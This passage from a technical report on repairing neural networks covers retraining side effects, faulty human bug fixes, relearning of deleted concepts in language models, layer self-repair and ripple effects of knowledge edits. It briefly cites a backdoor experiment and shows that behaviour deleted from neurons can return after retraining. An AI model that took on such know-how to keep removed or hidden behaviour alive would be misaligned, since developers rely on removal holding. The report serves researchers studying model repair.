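However, a developer would get many false alarms. The test data contained equal numbers of broken and unbroken answers, but a real patch breaks only a small share. The best model caught 92% of the breakages, and its precision implies that it also flagged about 15% of the answers that stayed correct. For a patch that breaks 100 of 10,000 correct answers, the model would flag about 92 of those 100 and about 1,500 answers that would stay correct. These flags could help a developer choose which inputs to check first. The test inputs came from the same nine repairs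 as the training inputs, so the accuracy might be lower on a new network.

### How many correct answers does retraining break?

Retraining can raise a network's accuracy and still break many answers that used to be right. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) calls these negative flips and measures them on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The paper gives rates as shares of all images, so the table converts them into counts per 10,000 images and adds the break rate as this report defines it.

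| New network | Right before | Newly wrong | Newly right | Break rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same design, trained again | 6,976 | 644 | 639 | 9.2% |
| Larger design | 6,976 | 489 | 928 | 7.0% |
| Twice the data, trained from scratch | 7,142 | 398 | 891 | 5.6% |
| Twice the data, old network fine-tuned | 7,142 | 328 | 694 | 4.6% |

In the first row, the two networks had almost the same accuracy, yet the second was wrong on 9.2% of the images that the first had labelled correctly. Training starts from random weights, and networks with different starting weights make different mistakes. Fine-tuning the first network on more data reduced these new errors but did not eliminate them.

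All these break rates are higher than RepTran's average of 1.5%, but retraining also corrected hundreds of mistakes. The tests are not directly comparable, because the ImageNet networks were less accurate than those RepTran repaired and probably had more uncertain answers that could break. Tokui and colleagues repaired and retrained the same networks, which allows a closer comparison. The 2019 version of Arachne broke fewer correct answers than retraining from scratch on two of their three CIFAR-10 networks, but nearly three times as many on the third.

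Developers can also retrain a network in a way that introduces fewer new errors. Yan and colleagues added a term to the loss that penalizes differences between the new and old networks' outputs, with six times as much weight on images that the old network had right. When they retrained the same design, this reduced the newly wrong answers from 644 to 235 per 10,000 images, while the overall error rate rose by only about 0.2 percentage points. The simpler method of giving previously correct images more weight in the ordinary loss reduced them only to 572. On iNaturalist, a dataset of plant and animal photographs, the simpler method raised the number from 777 to 1,107.

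A fair comparison should therefore include a version of retraining that protects old answers, as most localized repair methods do. Researchers now use negative flips to assess updates to language models as well as image classifiers, according to *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026).

### How often are human bug fixes faulty?

Programmers introduce new problems when they fix old ones. In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (2011), Yin, Yuan and colleagues examined fixes to Linux, FreeBSD, OpenSolaris and a commercial operating system. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the sampled fixes for bugs found after release were incorrect and affected users. The rate was 39% for concurrency bugs, which depend on the timing of simultaneous operations. Developers who had never worked on the affected files wrote 27% of the incorrect fixes.

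Estimates vary with what researchers count. *Security Fix Dynamics* (2026) cites an industry estimate that about 7% of repairs introduce a new defect. It also cites a 2026 finding that fixes for earlier vulnerabilities introduced 3.2% of the catalogued vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel. The second figure is a share of vulnerabilities, not of security fixes.

Faulty human fixes sometimes leave part of the original flaw in place rather than moving it elsewhere. *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes* (2025) studied 26 faulty security fixes in the Linux kernel. Eleven left some of the original defects unrepaired, and the other 15 repaired the original defects improperly or introduced new ones.

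These figures are shares of fixes, so they can't be compared directly with a network's break rate, which is a share of inputs. If a single broken answer made a patch faulty, all 18 of RepTran's repairs would count as faulty. Still, human programmers also write faulty fixes, which is a reason not to demand perfection from either kind of automated repair.

### Removed behaviour can return in other neurons

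Later training can rebuild a behaviour elsewhere in a network after the neurons associated with it are deleted. Lo, Cohen and Barez tested this in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024), using small language models trained to find names of people, places and organisations in text. They ranked the neurons by how differently each responded to place names, deleted the top half and retrained the models on the same task.

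DistilBERT's F1 score fell from 0.937 to 0.034 after the deletion, then rose to 0.915 after two passes through the training data and 0.928 after eight. The F1 score combines the share of names the model found with the share of its labels that were right, and a perfect score is 1.

The recovered ability was in different parts of the network. Before the deletion, neurons that ranked highly for place names were most common in the last layer, but after retraining they were most common two layers earlier. One neuron that had responded to words such as "Bronze" and "Egyptian" also responded to "Maltese" and "Damascus" after retraining. Neurons that gained the ability often seem to have had a related role already, although Lo and colleagues caution that the relationship is not clear.

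The experiment by Lo and colleagues is weak evidence that the deleted behaviour survived. The new training data contained labelled place names, so it could have taught the task to any similar network. Unlike Min and colleagues in their backdoor experiment, Lo and colleagues did not check this with a control network.

In another model, DistilGPT2, deleting the chosen neurons lowered the score only from 0.434 to 0.385, while deleting the same number at random lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219. The chosen neurons were therefore not the ones this model depended on most. The randomly pruned model also recovered fully after eight passes. A developer who deletes neurons to remove a behaviour should test for that behaviour again after any further training.

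### Other parts can compensate immediately

A behaviour can also partly survive a deletion without further training. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disabled one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated for some of the loss.

Part of the effect comes from layer normalization, in which transformers repeatedly rescale their internal signals to a standard size. In a simplified version, suppose two components contribute signals of 3 and 4 in perpendicular directions. Their combined length is 5, so rescaling to a length of 1 turns the 4 into 0.8. Deleting the first component leaves a length of 4, so rescaling turns the same signal into 1. The surviving component now has more influence even though it has not changed. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) examined the words on which an attention head, one unit of an attention layer,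 had the largest direct effect. Rescaling made up for about 30% of the head's effect on average, but the compensation varied greatly between cases.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most compensation comes from components that were already counteracting the deleted one. Suppose a neuron adds 5 points to the right answer, a later neuron that reads its signal subtracts 2, and the rest of the network adds 4, for a total of 7. Deleting the first neuron removes its 5 points, but it also removes the signal that caused the second neuron to subtract 2, so the total falls only to 4. The network appears to have replaced 2 of the lost points, although no component has taken on a new function.

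To test this, they asked four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the total effect on the answer. They gradually weakened and then reversed the signal from these neurons, and measured how other components responded. Their hypothesis predicts a straight line:

contribution of a component = a + γλ

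Here a and γ are constants for each component, and λ is the strength of the original signal (1 when normal, 0 when absent and −1 when reversed). In the example above, the opposing neuron has a = 0 and γ = −2, so its contribution is −2, 0 and 2 in those three cases. If a backup switched on only after a failure, a plot of its contribution against λ would bend instead of forming a straight line.

Of the 81 components that the signal could reach, 68 responded to it reliably, and 52 of these worked against it. Lines fitted to the responses at three signal strengths predicted the responses at intermediate strengths fairly well. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation that Ahmad and colleagues examined, much less than the earlier work might suggest, although the tasks and measurements differed. They chose components associated with words for truth and falsity, so other kinds of behaviour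 may work differently.

Compensation matters most for repairs that choose neurons by their individual contributions, because deleting a neuron may change the behaviour less than expected. Arachne and RepTran avoid this problem when they evaluate a patch because they run the whole network, so the result already includes any compensation.

### An edited fact can conflict with related facts

When a developer changes one fact in a language model, other answers should change with it. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) calls these further changes ripple effects and introduces a benchmark, RippleEdits, to test them. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) lists the benchmark's six types of test. The table illustrates them with an invented edit that adds Beth as a sister of Anna, a novelist who already has a brother named Carl.

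| Type of test | What the edited model should know |
|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Anna is Beth's sister |
| Compositionality I | The birthplace of Anna's sister is Beth's birthplace |
| Compositionality II | Beth is the sister of the author of Anna's novel |
| Subject aliasing | Beth is also the sister of the person with Anna's pen name |
| Preservation | Carl is still Anna's brother |
| Relation specificity | Anna's own birthplace has not changed |

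The editing methods tested in 2023 often failed to make these related answers consistent. Models did worst on the two compositionality tests, which require combining two facts. *RIPPLECOT* reports that edited models generally do worse as questions require more reasoning steps. An editing method can therefore correct every original answer and still leave the model giving contradictory answers to related questions. The equivalent mistake in a program would be to correct a tax rate in one file and leave the old rate in another, but a programmer can search the code for the second copy.

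*Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) offers an explanation based on gradients. An edit spreads more readily between two facts when the gradients of their losses point in similar directions. For a small training step on fact A, the effect on fact B is approximately:

change in B's loss = −learning rate × (A's gradient · B's gradient)

The dot product of two gradients multiplies their matching entries and adds the results. Suppose A's gradient is (3, 4) and the learning rate is 0.01. If B's gradient is (4, 3), a gradient step on A lowers B's loss by 0.24, so the model improves at both. If B's gradient is (4, −3), B's loss does not change. If it is (−4, −3), B's loss rises by 0.24, so training the model on A makes it worse at B.

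These directions may not match the logical connections between facts, so an edit may fail to update a fact that depends on it and change one that does not. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) uses "ripple effect" for these unwanted changes and aims to eliminate them, whereas RippleEdits also tests for changes that should happen. A method that prevented every change except the edit itself would do well by the paper's standard but fail many of the RippleEdits tests.

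### Small side effects can accumulate

When developers edit many facts over time, each edit can disturb earlier ones. With ROME, for example, an edit for one subject also changes the output for any other subject whose vector overlaps with the first subject's vector. Suppose two subjects have the vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and ignore ROME's adjustment for ordinary text. The first edit gives exactly the desired output for the first subject. If the second edit then adds a correction Δ to the output for the second subject, it also adds 0.6Δ to the output for the first, so the first edit may still work but is no longer exact.

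Even tiny overlaps can matter after enough edits. If each edit moves an unrelated output by 0.01 in a random direction, the typical total movement is 0.1 after 100 edits and 1 after 10,000, because random movements partly cancel. If every edit moves it in the same direction, the total after 10,000 edits is 100. In either case, a test after any single edit could show almost no damage.

RippleEdits makes one edit at a time and checks only closely related facts, so it cannot measure this accumulation. Its 2023 results may also understate what newer editing methods can do. Programmers guard against the same problem by keeping the test for every bug they fix and running it again after each later change. After each new batch of edits, a model developer could likewise retest all the earlier edits, the facts that depend on them and a sample of unrelated questions.
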